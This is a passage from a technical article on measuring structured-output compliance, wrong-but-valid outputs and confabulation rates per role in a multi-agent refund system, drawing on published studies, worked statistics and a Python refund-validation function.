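| Router | 2,000 | 1,998 | 99.9% | 99.6–99.97% |
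| Planner | 2,000 | 1,990 | 99.5% | 99.1–99.7% |
| Record-lookup agent | 2,000 | 1,980 | 99.0% | 98.5–99.4% |
| Refund agent | 400 | 394 | 98.5% | 96.8–99.3% |
| Reply writer | 2,000 | 1,996 | 99.8% | 99.5–99.9% |
| All roles pooled | 8,400 | 8,358 | 99.5% | |

A refund request passes through all five roles. If failures in different roles are independent, the chance that every first attempt is valid is the product of the rates:

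$$0.999 \times 0.995 \times 0.990 \times 0.985 \times 0.998 = 0.967$$

So about 13 of the 400 refund requests will need at least one retry, although no single role fails in more than 6 of its 400 cases or 20 of its 2,000.

Failures probably aren't independent, since a long, confused message could make several roles fail, but the effect here is limited. If no two failures fell on the same request, the chain's rate would be 100% minus the sum of the failure rates, which is also 96.7%. If failures overlapped as much as possible, it would equal the lowest role rate, 98.5%. The true rate must lie between these figures if the role rates hold for refund requests. They may not, because four of them come from all 2,000 requests, and refunds could be harder than parcel questions. With complete traces, the shop can measure the chain's rate directly by counting the runs in which every first attempt was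 valid.

The pooled rate of 99.5% is nearly useless for supervising the refund agent, which produces fewer than 5% of the outputs. If the agent's compliance fell to 90%, 40 of its 400 outputs would be invalid, but the pooled rate would fall only to 99.1%, which would look like noise on a dashboard. The refund agent is also the only role that can move money. A rare, high-stakes role like this one needs its own rate and alert.

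### How far a small count can be trusted

A rate from 400 outputs is an estimate of how the role would perform over many more. The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ outputs, the interval runs between

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

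where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Roughly speaking, it contains the true rates that would make the observed count unsurprising. For the refund agent, with $\hat p$ = 0.985 and $n$ = 400, it runs from 96.8% to 99.3%. The role's true failure rate could therefore be half the observed 1.5%, or twice as high.

The simpler textbook interval, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, works badly near 100%, where compliance rates usually are. It has zero width for a role with no failures, so 400 valid outputs out of 400 would imply that the true compliance rate is exactly 100%.

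When a sample contains no violations, the rule of three gives a quick upper bound on the violation rate. Suppose the shop finds no invalid arguments in 400 calls to `issue_refund`. If the true violation rate were $p$, the chance of seeing no violations in $n$ calls would be $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so the data are compatible with a violation rate of up to about 3/400, or 0.75%. (The Wilson interval gives 0.95%, mainly because it allows 2.5% of error on each side instead of 5% on one.) To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one call in a thousand is invalid, the shop would need 3,000 calls without a violation. At 400 calls a month, that would take seven and a half months, and the shop would have to start again if it changed the model or prompt.

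All of these formulas assume independent outputs. Ten failures caused by the same badly formatted product name are closer to one observation than to ten. Shapiro and colleagues therefore treat each distinct case as the unit of analysis, however many times they run it. A shop could do the same with order numbers, or check whether its failures come from a few orders.

### Six implementations of the same tasks

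The main experiment by Shapiro and colleagues, from November 2026, is a good test of how much the software around a model affects compliance. It also shows that a compliance rate is hard to interpret without the reasons for the failures. The experiment ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on the tasks through five agent libraries (PydanticAI, LangGraph, DSPy, Agno and CrewAI) and through a plain SDK, the provider's own client software with no agent library. All six setups requested structured output and used the same prompts, schemas and call limit.

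The experiment used five tasks with synthetic data: extracting fields from invoices and complaints, writing SQL queries, summarising reports, answering questions about a policy, and deciding how to route a support request. The extraction task had 100 cases and the others had 50 each. Running every case three times through each of six implementations produced 5,400 rows. Overall, 68.4% of the outputs passed the schema.

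| Implementation | Extraction | SQL | Summary | Policy | Routing | All | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PydanticAI | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.935 |
| LangGraph | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.940 |
| DSPy | 99.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 0.911 |
| Plain SDK | 33.3% | 33.3% | 64.0% | 35.3% | 33.3% | 38.8% | 0.367 |
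| Agno | 33.3% | 33.3% | 63.3% | 35.3% | 34.0% | 38.8% | 0.365 |
| CrewAI | 32.0% | 33.3% | 64.0% | 35.3% | 0.0% | 32.8% | 0.308 |

Three of the six implementations are close to perfect and three fail most of the time, so the average of 68.4% is not representative of any of them. All six use the same model and schemas. The paper concludes that the integration software is a risk in itself, but does not attribute the gap to any particular library feature.

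Even that may be too strong, because each case ran three times and several of the low rates are exactly one third, as would happen if one complete repetition worked and the other two failed for every case. The quality scores fit this explanation. Dividing the plain SDK's mean quality by its share of valid outputs gives 0.95, close to PydanticAI's 0.94, so its valid outputs were about as good. In the small retry test, the plain SDK's outputs were 100% valid, while DSPy's were only 80% valid, despite being almost perfect in the main run. The paper doesn't explain these differences.

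A rate limit, an outage or a defect that affected whole repetitions could have produced the pattern. Because failed calls stay in the denominator, any of these would look the same in the table as a model that can't follow a schema. The paper classifies transport problems separately from schema violations, but its compliance table combines them. I would not choose a library based on these numbers, but the case for logging a reason with every failure is much stronger.

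The study also tests for interactions, meaning combinations of implementation and task that do better or worse than their averages would predict. If $q_{ft}$ is the mean quality for implementation $f$ on task $t$, the interaction is

$$q_{ft} - \bar q_f - \bar q_t + \bar q$$

where $\bar q_f$ is the implementation's average, $\bar q_t$ the task's average and $\bar q$ the overall average. The largest is CrewAI on routing, at −0.243. This one is harder to put down to an outage, because CrewAI got no valid output in any of 150 attempts, while the same library succeeded about a third of the time on three other tasks. DSPy's quality was 0.076 lower than expected on SQL, even though all its SQL outputs were valid. The three weak implementations did better than expected on summaries. The paper attributes this to an easier task, but if whole repetitions failed, it could also be an accident of timing.

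The CrewAI result is the most instructive for a system of several agents. If the shop changed its library and checked only the average compliance rate, it could miss that one role had stopped working entirely. A high rate also would not show that the content was right, since 642 of the 1,194 valid extraction outputs scored below the study's quality threshold of 0.99.

### What is known about real roles

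Very little published data breaks compliance down by agent role. Benchmarks usually report it by model, decoding engine or type of schema. Shapiro and colleagues report it by task, where a single call represents a role. Their routing task resembles the shop's router, but its input is always clean and never comes from another agent.

Mulian, Galanti and colleagues (2026) come closer in *AgentFixer*. They ran CUGA, an IBM system with eight agents, on 24 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps such as Amazon and Spotify. They tested it with GPT-4o, Mistral Medium and Llama 4 and recorded 1,940 model calls. Fifteen automated tools then looked for problems in the prompts, inputs and outputs of seven of the agents.

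The paper reports large differences between roles but gives no rate for any of them. The API Planner, which plans calls to the apps, had many problems in almost every category. The Task Analyzer, which starts every run, often had inputs and outputs that did not match its instructions. Task Decomposition had few such problems. Nearly every agent's prompt lacked instructions for unusual cases such as empty inputs.

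Some of the API Planner's problems came from the input it received. Its instructions require the input to include a summary of key observations, but in some runs the summary was missing. In another case, a field was named `applications` when the schema required `available_apps`. An operator who attributed these failures to the agent where they appeared would blame the wrong one. The shop's coordinating program checks each output as it leaves its role, so it assigns the failure to the role that produced it.

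These findings are not compliance rates in the sense used here. A judge model, a language model that labels other models' outputs, did the schema checks by comparing each output with the prompt. This method can catch violations of requirements stated only in prose, but it can also flag harmless deviations. The tools reported problems at rates of 64% to 88%, which Mulian and colleagues attribute to the tools' sensitivity, and GPT-4o still solved 14 of the 24 tasks. An ordinary validator would be cheaper and would give the same result every time.

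The paper offers some evidence that finding problems by role is worthwhile. After the team revised the prompts for planning, question answering, actions and task decomposition, the share of 204 web tasks solved in at least one of three tries rose from 47% to 52% with GPT-4o, from 38% to 46% with Llama 4 and from 35% to 42% with Mistral. The revisions changed much more than the output format, so the gains can't be credited to schema compliance alone. The team also gave every agent a parser that tries strict validation first and then looser repairs, which can raise only final compliance.

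## Outputs that fit the schema and are wrong

Because the compliance rate counts an invented 79.00 as a success, operators need a second number for outputs that pass their schema and carry incorrect content. If $W$ of the $N$ outputs due from a role are like this, then

$$\text{wrong-but-valid rate} = \frac{W}{N}$$

Suppose reviewers compare the refund agent's 400 first attempts from one month with the order records and the refund rules, and find the following:

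| | Content correct | Content wrong or missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the schema | 382 | 12 | 394 |
| Fails the schema | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 384 | 16 | 400 |

Compliance is 98.5%, as before, and would be the same if all 394 valid outputs were wrong. The wrong-but-valid rate is 12/400, or 3.0%. The coordinating program stops all six outputs in the second row, including two that had the right refund in the wrong format. It accepts the twelve wrong but valid outputs, any of which could send a customer the wrong sum.

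Retries can raise both compliance and the wrong-but-valid rate. If one of the four outputs that a retry makes valid contains a wrong amount, the wrong-but-valid rate rises to 13/400.

Identifying the wrong outputs takes the most effort, since it requires an answer key, a record to compare with, or a reviewer. Checking a random sample of the valid outputs is enough to estimate the error rate, though a small sample gives only a rough figure. Three errors in 100, for example, give a 95% interval of 1.0% to 8.5%. Shapiro and colleagues recommend logging the provider's output, the schema result and the scorer's or reviewer's verdict as three separate events.

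### Whether enforcing a schema makes the content worse

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested whether constrained decoding changes the answer as well as its format. The paper is unrelated to the similarly titled study of suppressed tool calls. In the main experiment, each of three models (0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters) attempted 1,000 synthetic problems in arithmetic, joining letters, tracking objects, logic and choosing tool arguments. In one condition the prompt asked for JSON, and in another the decoder enforced a schema with room only for the answer.

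Enforcement raised validity from 61.5% to 100%, but answer accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0% and the wrong-but-valid rate rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. Ray's figures also allow a fuller breakdown, in which the last two rows follow by subtraction:

| Share of outputs | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and correct | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid and wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |
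| Invalid, with the right answer | 7.7% | 0% |
| Invalid, with a wrong answer | 30.8% | 0% |

A program that discards invalid output would have had nearly the same number of correct answers to use with or without schema enforcement. Enforcement mainly made failures harder to detect. Without it, 38.5% of outputs failed visibly and could have triggered a retry, while with it practically every failure fit the schema.

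Ray attributes the loss of accuracy to small models' limited capacity to solve and format at once, and to rigid schemas getting in the way of intermediate steps. The arithmetic results fit this explanation well, with correct answers falling from 32.2% to 5.3%. In a smaller test on four models, 40.7% of answers were correct when the model solved the problem before the answer was formatted, compared with 26.8% under the answer-only schema. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) reports that a similar remedy, a free draft before the constrained output, raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score on school maths problems from 15.2% to 39.0%.

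The loss did not appear on every task or in every model. On logic problems, the share of valid and correct outputs rose from 27.2% to 33.3% with the schema, because the unconstrained models often put the right value in a malformed object. On letter-joining and tool arguments, the share was at or near zero in both conditions. One of the three models, SmolLM2-1.7B, did better with the schema.

Ray's most striking result, and the hardest to explain, came from a test in which Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar calls. Its output was 100% valid with and without enforcement, but the share of correct calls fell from 91.5% without it to 48.0% with it. Of the 104 incorrect calls under enforcement, 102 had only the duration wrong, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

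A lack of room for reasoning can't explain the error, because the request states the duration and the model only has to copy it. Masking alone can't explain it either. Every output was already valid without the mask, so a mask that blocked only invalid text would have had almost nothing to block. More likely causes are a grammar stricter than the schema (about spacing or field order, for example), a difference between the prompts, or a software fault. Ray attributes such effects to the combination of model, prompt, decoding engine and schema, and the data probably don't support a more specific explanation.

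In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) found that enforcing the schema left the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B unchanged at 55.5% and 54.5%, because both already produced valid tool calls every time. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised validity from 84.5% to 100% but accuracy only from 52.0% to 57.5%. A schema also can't determine whether a call is needed, and Mistral called a tool in 54% of the cases where it should have called none.

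On maths problems, however, Verma found that enforcing a JSON grammar cost Llama-3.1-8B 25.3 percentage points of accuracy and Qwen3-8B only 1.2. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, attribute most such losses to comparisons that use different prompts or output formats. Across eleven open models, they found that constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when both were the same. They also give a proof. Let $P(Y^*)$ be the probability of the correct answer, given a fixed prompt and fixed reasoning, and let $Z_t$ be the total probability of the tokens that the mask allows at step $t$ of that answer. Under the mask, the probability becomes

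$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \ge P(Y^*)$$

because no $Z_t$ exceeds 1. The proof requires that the schema permits the correct answer, and it starts after the reasoning is complete. It therefore doesn't exclude harm from a schema that leaves no room for reasoning, and Nguyen and colleagues themselves found that reasoning inside JSON can do worse than reasoning in free text.

Constrained decoding can also make small models more accurate. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models of up to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Llama-3.2-1B's content accuracy rose from 77.1% to 98.6% with the XGrammar engine. Most of the errors the engine fixed were formatting errors, such as prices written as text. When a task required a web search and an email, Qwen3-0.6B called only the search tool, with or without the engine, and the schema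 allowed it. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls and got full marks for an email whose body was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Ray's tests stop at 3 billion parameters, where enforcement still lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score by 15.3 points, so they are weak evidence about the large models that most companies rent. The risk seems highest where a role has to reason through a problem and its schema gives it nowhere to write the reasoning. In the refund system, that role is the refund agent, which has to count days and apply rules. The shop can test the agent by running the same cases with and without enforcement and comparing the content of the outputs.

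### How often valid output is wrong

Larger models still produce many outputs that fit the schema but contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* gives a model a text, a question and a schema, and compares each value in the answer with a checked reference. The text comes from Wikipedia passages, scanned documents and meeting transcripts, with images and audio already converted to text. Value accuracy is the share of reference values that the model matches exactly, and an output that fails the schema scores zero.

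The best value accuracy in the paper is 83.0% on Wikipedia text, 67.2% on documents and 23.7% on meetings. Interfaze's *Structured Output Benchmark (SOB) Leaderboard* has since added newer models. These were some of its combined scores in July 2026, before the release of the current frontier models:

| Model | Passes the schema | Values correct | Every value correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 82.0% | 54.2% |
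| GPT-5.4 | 99.3% | 79.8% | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.0% | 79.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.8% | 79.5% | 46.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.4% | 79.3% | 45.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99.3% | 78.7% | 42.4% |

Roughly 42% to 57% of records fit the schema but are wrong, calculated by subtracting the last column from the first. Some errors are serious, as when a model gave a product's target age as "25 to 35" although participants in the meeting had agreed on 15 to 35.

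The true error rate is probably much lower, because the scoring is very strict. "United States" counts as wrong if the reference has "American", and so does a correct list in a different order. One example schema requires a free-text `reasoning` field, which no model can be expected to match word for word. The benchmark also turns off models' reasoning where it can, and about 3% of its text references contain errors. Interfaze ranks its own model on the leaderboard, though not first. A company therefore can't use these numbers to predict its own error rate.

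Schema enforcement didn't close the gap here either, changing value accuracy for three models on the meeting transcripts by between −0.7 and +3.3 points. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 models and found that prompting strategies that secured a valid structure increased content errors.

### Values that change while an agent copies them

The lookup agent has a simpler job than the extraction agent because it only has to pass on values from a correct record, but it also makes copying errors. In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, Hoang measured these errors in a production travel agent over 200 trials, running the same 50 queries in each of four conditions. The agent received a list of real flights, saved from two search services, and a fixed instruction to present it. In three conditions, the model rewrote the list as Markdown, as a block of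 JSON, or under an enforced response schema.

The model corrupted 11% to 13% of the values in each of the three formats, and nothing in the output indicated an error. It changed times, shortened names and left out rows. The formats differed only on the longest lists, where some outputs lost rows silently and others broke off when the connection reached its streaming limit. The enforced schema handled those lists but took 1.5 times as long.

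In the fourth condition, the program sent the flight data directly to the user's screen as typed events, alongside the model's text. Fidelity was 100% "by construction" because the model never copied a value. The response was also 3.8 times faster than with Markdown.

Hoang's follow-up, *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026), used whole conversations in which users narrowed down a list of flights over several turns. One agent rewrote the table at every turn. The other left the records in storage, where ordinary code filtered them. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rewriting agent got 45.7% of 339 turns fully correct, while the other agent got 92.3% fully correct.

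Success depended mostly on the length of the table. Rewriting succeeded in 83% of runs with five rows and 6% of runs with a hundred. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, but succeeded in only half of the runs with 198 rows. In 96 of 99 failures that Hoang audited, almost every value was real but the set of rows was wrong. One answer contained only 55 of 74 flights, and the next turn filtered those 55. Such a table would pass a check that each value appears in the source, so a validator also has to compare the number of rows and their identifiers with the source.

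Storage doesn't prevent every error. In 22 of the 26 turns that the second agent got wrong, the model had sent the filter the wrong request. Hoang works for the company that runs the travel agent. The models are from 2024 and 2025, so the exact thresholds are probably out of date.

The remedy is easy to apply to the refund system. The coordinating program can copy the amount and delivery date from the `get_order` response into the lookup output, just as it can supply the order number, so the agent only has to report the status.

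### Checks that a schema cannot express

When an agent does have to produce a value, a semantic validator can test whether that value is correct once the output has passed the schema check. Standard JSON Schema can do a little of this testing. For example, the refund schema could use the `if` and `then` keywords to require a payment reference whenever the decision is `refunded`. But JSON Schema can't compare the values of two fields, look up an order or read a tool's response.

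| Type of check | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Cross-field rule | The refund date is not earlier than the request date |
| Lookup against records | The order belongs to this customer and has no earlier refund |
| Comparison with the source value | The amount in the final answer equals the amount that `issue_refund` confirmed |

Cross-field rules are easy to apply but may catch few errors. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* applied four and found no violations in the 2,875 attempts that passed the single-field checks. The other 1,122 attempts failed before any cross-field rule ran.

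Outputs that fit a schema can still contain errors that a lookup could catch. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) tested four open models on 300 restaurant orders. With an enforced schema, every output was valid, but the share that exactly matched the correct order ranged from 81.3% for GPT-OSS-120B down to 2.0% for Gemma-2-2B. This scoring is strict and counts a missing default size as an error. More worryingly, some models accepted orders that the menu or the customer's diet ruled out. GPT-OSS-120B accepted none, but these made up 14.3% of all cases for Qwen3-30B and 41.7% for Gemma. For example, Qwen accepted the order "No dairy for me, add cheese sauce to fries". A schema can require a whole number of portions, but detecting the dairy requires checking the order against the menu.

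Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested an airline agent whose tools carried out any well-formed request, even one that broke the airline's rules. They found that 78% of the agent's failures left a wrong booking in the database without an error message. The researchers put four checks, written in ordinary code, in front of the tools to read the database before each change and block any change that broke the rules. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds found nearly the same gain. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that test was not repeated.

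The check on whether a booking could be cancelled produced almost all of the gain, and all 161 of its interventions were correct. A check on baggage was correct in only 2 of its 42 interventions. Operators should therefore review what each check blocks, because an inaccurate check hinders the agent. In a retail test where the tools already enforced the rules, extra checks brought no improvement.

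Some systems use another language model to check argument values. *Gecko* (2026), a simulation environment for tool calls, prompts its validator model to treat an argument as valid when the model is uncertain. With `issue_refund`, that default would allow doubtful payments. Code can check the amount, the owner of the order and the delivery date exactly, because they are all in a database.

### A check for the refund agent

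The following function runs after the schema check and before `issue_refund`. It assumes that the shop always refunds the full price and that the coordinating program supplies the order number.

```python
def check_refund(amount, case, orders, payments):
    order = orders.get(case.order_id)      # the shop's database
    if order is None or order.amount_paid is None \
            or order.delivered_on is None:
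        return ["order record is incomplete"]

    problems = []
    if order.customer_id != case.customer_id:
        problems.append("order belongs to another customer")
    if amount != order.amount_paid:
        problems.append("amount differs from the original payment")
    days = (case.requested_on - order.delivered_on).days
    if not 0 <= days <= 30:
        problems.append("request is outside the 30-day window")
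    if payments.total_refunded(case.order_id) > 0:
        problems.append("order already has a refund")
    return problems
```

To check the refund agent's amount, the function reads the order from the database rather than from the lookup agent's output, which might contain an invented figure. For order A-1047, a request to refund 79.00 passes the schema but fails this check because the customer paid 84.00. If the router picks up a wrong order number, the customer check will usually catch it.

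The payment can go ahead if the function returns an empty list, but the case should go to a person if the function returns anything else or crashes. Reddy and colleagues' checks let the request through when they crash, which avoids needless blocks in an experiment but is the wrong default for money. After the payment, a second check should confirm that the amount and reference in the agent's final answer match the response from `issue_refund`. The reply writer's message is free text and needs a different kind of grounding check.

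If the database is right, every rejection is a valid but wrong tool call that the shop has found without a reviewer. Rejections give only a minimum count of the agent's errors, because no record shows whether the kettle really arrived cracked. The function also runs only when the agent tries to pay, so it misses refunds the agent wrongly refuses, and reviewers have to sample refusals separately.

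## Detecting confabulation and computing its rate

Any sentence in the reply writer's free-text message could state something that no record supports. Measuring how often that happens takes six steps:

1. Draw a sample of runs from the logs, with a known chance of selection for each role.
2. Split each sampled output into separate factual claims.
3. Attach the evidence that each claim should rest on.
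4. Label each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
5. Correct the rate for labelling mistakes.
6. Report a rate for each role, with its counts and an interval.

### From a message to labelled claims

Suppose the reply writer tells the customer that the shop has refunded 84.00 euros for order A-1047, that the money will arrive within three working days, and that the shop has reported the crack to the manufacturer. The message contains four claims:

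| Claim | Evidence it should rest on | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The shop has refunded order A-1047 | Response from `issue_refund` | Supported |
| The refund is 84.00 euros | Amount in that response | Supported |
| The money arrives within three working days | Refund rules in the agent's input, which give no time | Unsupported |
| The shop has told the manufacturer | A tool call, but the trace contains none | Unsupported |

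Unsupported and contradicted claims both count as confabulation. Greetings, apologies and questions are left out of the count because they contain no claims that need evidence. The rate also depends on how a labeller splits the text into claims. If the message also confirmed that the customer had ordered a kettle, the share of unsupported claims would fall from two in four to two in five, even though the customer would be no better informed.

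The evidence for a claim is whatever the agent had received when it generated the output. If the lookup agent invents 79.00 and the reply writer repeats it, the reply writer's input supports the figure. The shop should count that confabulation once, against the lookup agent, or it will rewrite the wrong agent's instructions.

### What code, judge models and people miss

| Labeller | Good at catching | Likely to miss |
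|---|---|---|
| Code | Amounts, dates and order numbers that appear in no tool result; claimed actions with no matching call | Paraphrased claims; a real value attached to the wrong thing |
| Judge model | Paraphrases and implied claims | Plausible inventions, if it does not see the trace |
| Human reviewer | Ambiguous wording and unusual cases | The same inventions, for the same reason |

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) compared all three on agents with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Most of these tools always return the same result for the same arguments, so a program can work out what the agent should have received. Gurram's validator uses this to check the tools called, the arguments, the final state of the data, and whether the correct tool results support every value in the answer.

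Three people labelled 100 runs and agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.88 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement). But they had seen only descriptions of the tasks, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and not the correct answers. The validator could check 85 of the runs, and its result differed from the majority label on 18. The recomputed tool results supported the validator in 16 of these and the labellers in none, with two unclear. In eight of the 18, the agent had called no tool and had described a plausible result. One adjudicator settled the disagreements, and Gurram developed the validator partly on the same data, so the validator's true accuracy may be somewhat lower.

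Judge models that saw the same descriptions did no better. Their agreement with the human majority ranged from 0.21 to 0.72 across 17 combinations of model and prompt. This is strong evidence against labelling without the trace, but only weak evidence against using judges that receive the trace.

Checks written in code can also fail. One of Gurram's checks withheld any answer containing a number that appeared in no tool result, but it mistook list numbering and parts of dates for invented values. It also had nothing to compare the answer against when the agent had called no tool. A second rule can cover that case by flagging any answer that reports a tool result when the trace contains no tool call.

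*SEAR* (Zhang, Zheng and Xu, 2026) describes a judge for production traffic that evaluates only a sample of requests, because judging all of them would cost too much. The judge chooses from defined labels instead of giving numeric scores, since earlier research found that judges are poor at distinguishing nearby values such as 90 and 93. It also answers overlapping questions, such as whether a request needed a tool, whether the model called one and who was responsible for any problem. A database query then finds contradictory answers, and a stronger model can judge those cases again.

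A sensible approach for the refund system is to have code check values and actions, a judge with the full trace label the remaining claims, and people review a sample of both. Claims that reviewers confirm as confabulated then go into incident records.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge's sensitivity is the share of real confabulations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of supported claims that it correctly leaves alone. If $p$ is the true confabulation rate, the judge flags real cases at a rate of $p \times Se$ and supported claims at a rate of $(1-p)(1-Sp)$. The observed rate $o$ is the sum of the two, and solving for $p$ gives

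$$p = \frac{o + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Suppose the judge flags 5% of claims, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.97. Then

$$p = \frac{0.05 + 0.97 - 1}{0.85 + 0.97 - 1} = \frac{0.02}{0.82} \approx 2.4\%$$

The true confabulation rate is about half the observed one. Out of 1,000 claims, the judge flags 50, but only 21 of those are confabulated and the other 29 are supported. It also misses about 3 of the roughly 24 confabulated claims. When confabulation is rare, even a small error rate on supported claims can produce more false alarms than correct flags.

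The correction is therefore very sensitive to the specificity. If the shop estimated 0.97 from 200 supported claims, six of which the judge wrongly flagged, the 95% interval for the specificity runs from 93.6% to 98.6%. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from zero to 4.3%. With 2,000 supported claims and the same specificity, the range for the corrected rate narrows to between 1.4% and 3.2%. A negative result means false alarms alone could explain every flag.

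The shop can have people review all the flagged claims and a random sample of the unflagged ones, so that it doesn't rely on an old calibration. Suppose they confirm 21 of the 50 flagged claims and find one confabulation in a sample of 300 from the 950 unflagged claims. At that rate, the 950 would contain about three, so the total is about 24 in 1,000, or 2.4% again. This estimate is quite uncertain (about 2.2% to 3.9%) because the sample contained only one missed case, but the review also gives the shop a list of confirmed cases.

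### Sampling the rare, costly roles

Reviewers can read only part of the traffic, and a simple random sample would include few of the refund agent's outputs. The agent produces 400 of the 8,400 outputs in a month, so a sample of 500 would contain about 24 from it. If eight of the 400 contain a confabulation, a sample of 24 has a 61% chance of including none of the eight.

Stratified sampling sets a separate sample size for each role. The shop could review 200 refund outputs, which would reduce the chance of missing all eight to about 0.4%, and 75 outputs from each of the other roles. In this invented example, the reviewers find six outputs with a confabulation:

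| Role | Outputs | Reviewed | With a confabulation | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router | 2,000 | 75 | 0 | 0% | 0–4.9% |
| Planner | 2,000 | 75 | 0 | 0% | 0–4.9% |
| Record-lookup agent | 2,000 | 75 | 0 | 0% | 0–4.9% |
| Refund agent | 400 | 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 0.8–5.0% |
| Reply writer | 2,000 | 75 | 2 | 2.7% | 0.7–9.2% |

Dividing six by 500 would give an overall rate of 1.2%, but this overstates the problem because the refund agent makes up 40% of the sample and less than 5% of the traffic. The overall rate has to weight each role's rate $\hat p_h$ by its number of outputs $N_h$:

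$$\hat p = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat p_h = \frac{400 \times 0.020 + 2{,}000 \times 0.027}{8{,}400} \approx 0.7\%$$

The shop can use the same method to oversample suspicious runs, such as those in which the lookup agent never called `get_order`. If it records each run's chance of selection, it can weight the results to represent all traffic.

### Claims, responses and runs

The confabulation rate depends on the unit counted. Suppose the reply writer sends 2,000 messages with four claims each, and 80 of the 8,000 claims are unsupported. The claim-level rate is 1.0%. If each unsupported claim is in a different message, 80 messages are affected and the response-level rate is 4.0%. If the unsupported claims occur four to a message, 20 messages are affected and the response-level rate is 1.0%. A run counts as affected if any of its roles confabulates, so another 40 runs with a confabulation in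 an earlier role would raise the run-level rate from 4.0% to 6.0%.

In 2025, OpenAI published rates for ChatGPT production traffic, with web browsing enabled, in two of these units:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
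| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

o3 was slightly more accurate than GPT-4o when measured by claim, but slightly less accurate when measured by response. Readers also can't convert one rate into the other. GPT-4o made about 7.8 claims per response, so if errors were independent, roughly two thirds of its responses would have contained at least one. The published rate of 20.6% is much lower because it counts only major errors, and perhaps also because errors cluster. These figures measure factual accuracy rather than whether a trace supports each claim, but the choice of unit has the same effect on both.

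Two OpenAI system cards from 2026 use a harder test, drawn from conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. They measure how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absolute rates should be much higher than in production. A company can therefore use the test to compare models, but not to predict how many of its customers will receive a false statement.

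OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also describes a method that comes closer to measuring a production rate. OpenAI took a random sample of past conversations, had the new model regenerate the last reply in each, and used a judge to label the new replies for several kinds of misbehaviour, including fabricated facts. It used these labels to forecast how often each kind would occur per 100,000 replies. When OpenAI tested the method on an older model, the simulated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI describes the rate of fabricated facts as very low but notes that the judge has lower precision for this category, which means a larger share of the replies it flags are false alarms.

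Some rates are published without a stated unit. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for the model, lists 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the post briefly gave 2% and 9.4% before returning to the original figures. OpenAI attributed changes in its evaluations to corrections and to noise of a few percentage points between test runs. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card does not give the number of test items. If there were 120 items, five errors would give 4.2% with an interval from 1.8% to 9.4%, and the difference between 2% and 4.2% could easily be chance.

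### When the denominator leaves out correct answers

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark of factual questions that models answer from memory, without tools or documents. The benchmarking firm that runs it publishes a "hallucination rate" that is easy to misread. As Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it,

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

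Correct answers do not appear in the denominator. The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. To get the share of all questions with a wrong answer, a reader has to multiply the rate by the share of questions the model did not get right:

| Model | Question set | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
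| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | v1.1 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | v1.1 | – | 4% | at most 4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | earlier | 67.2% | 72.6% | 23.8% |
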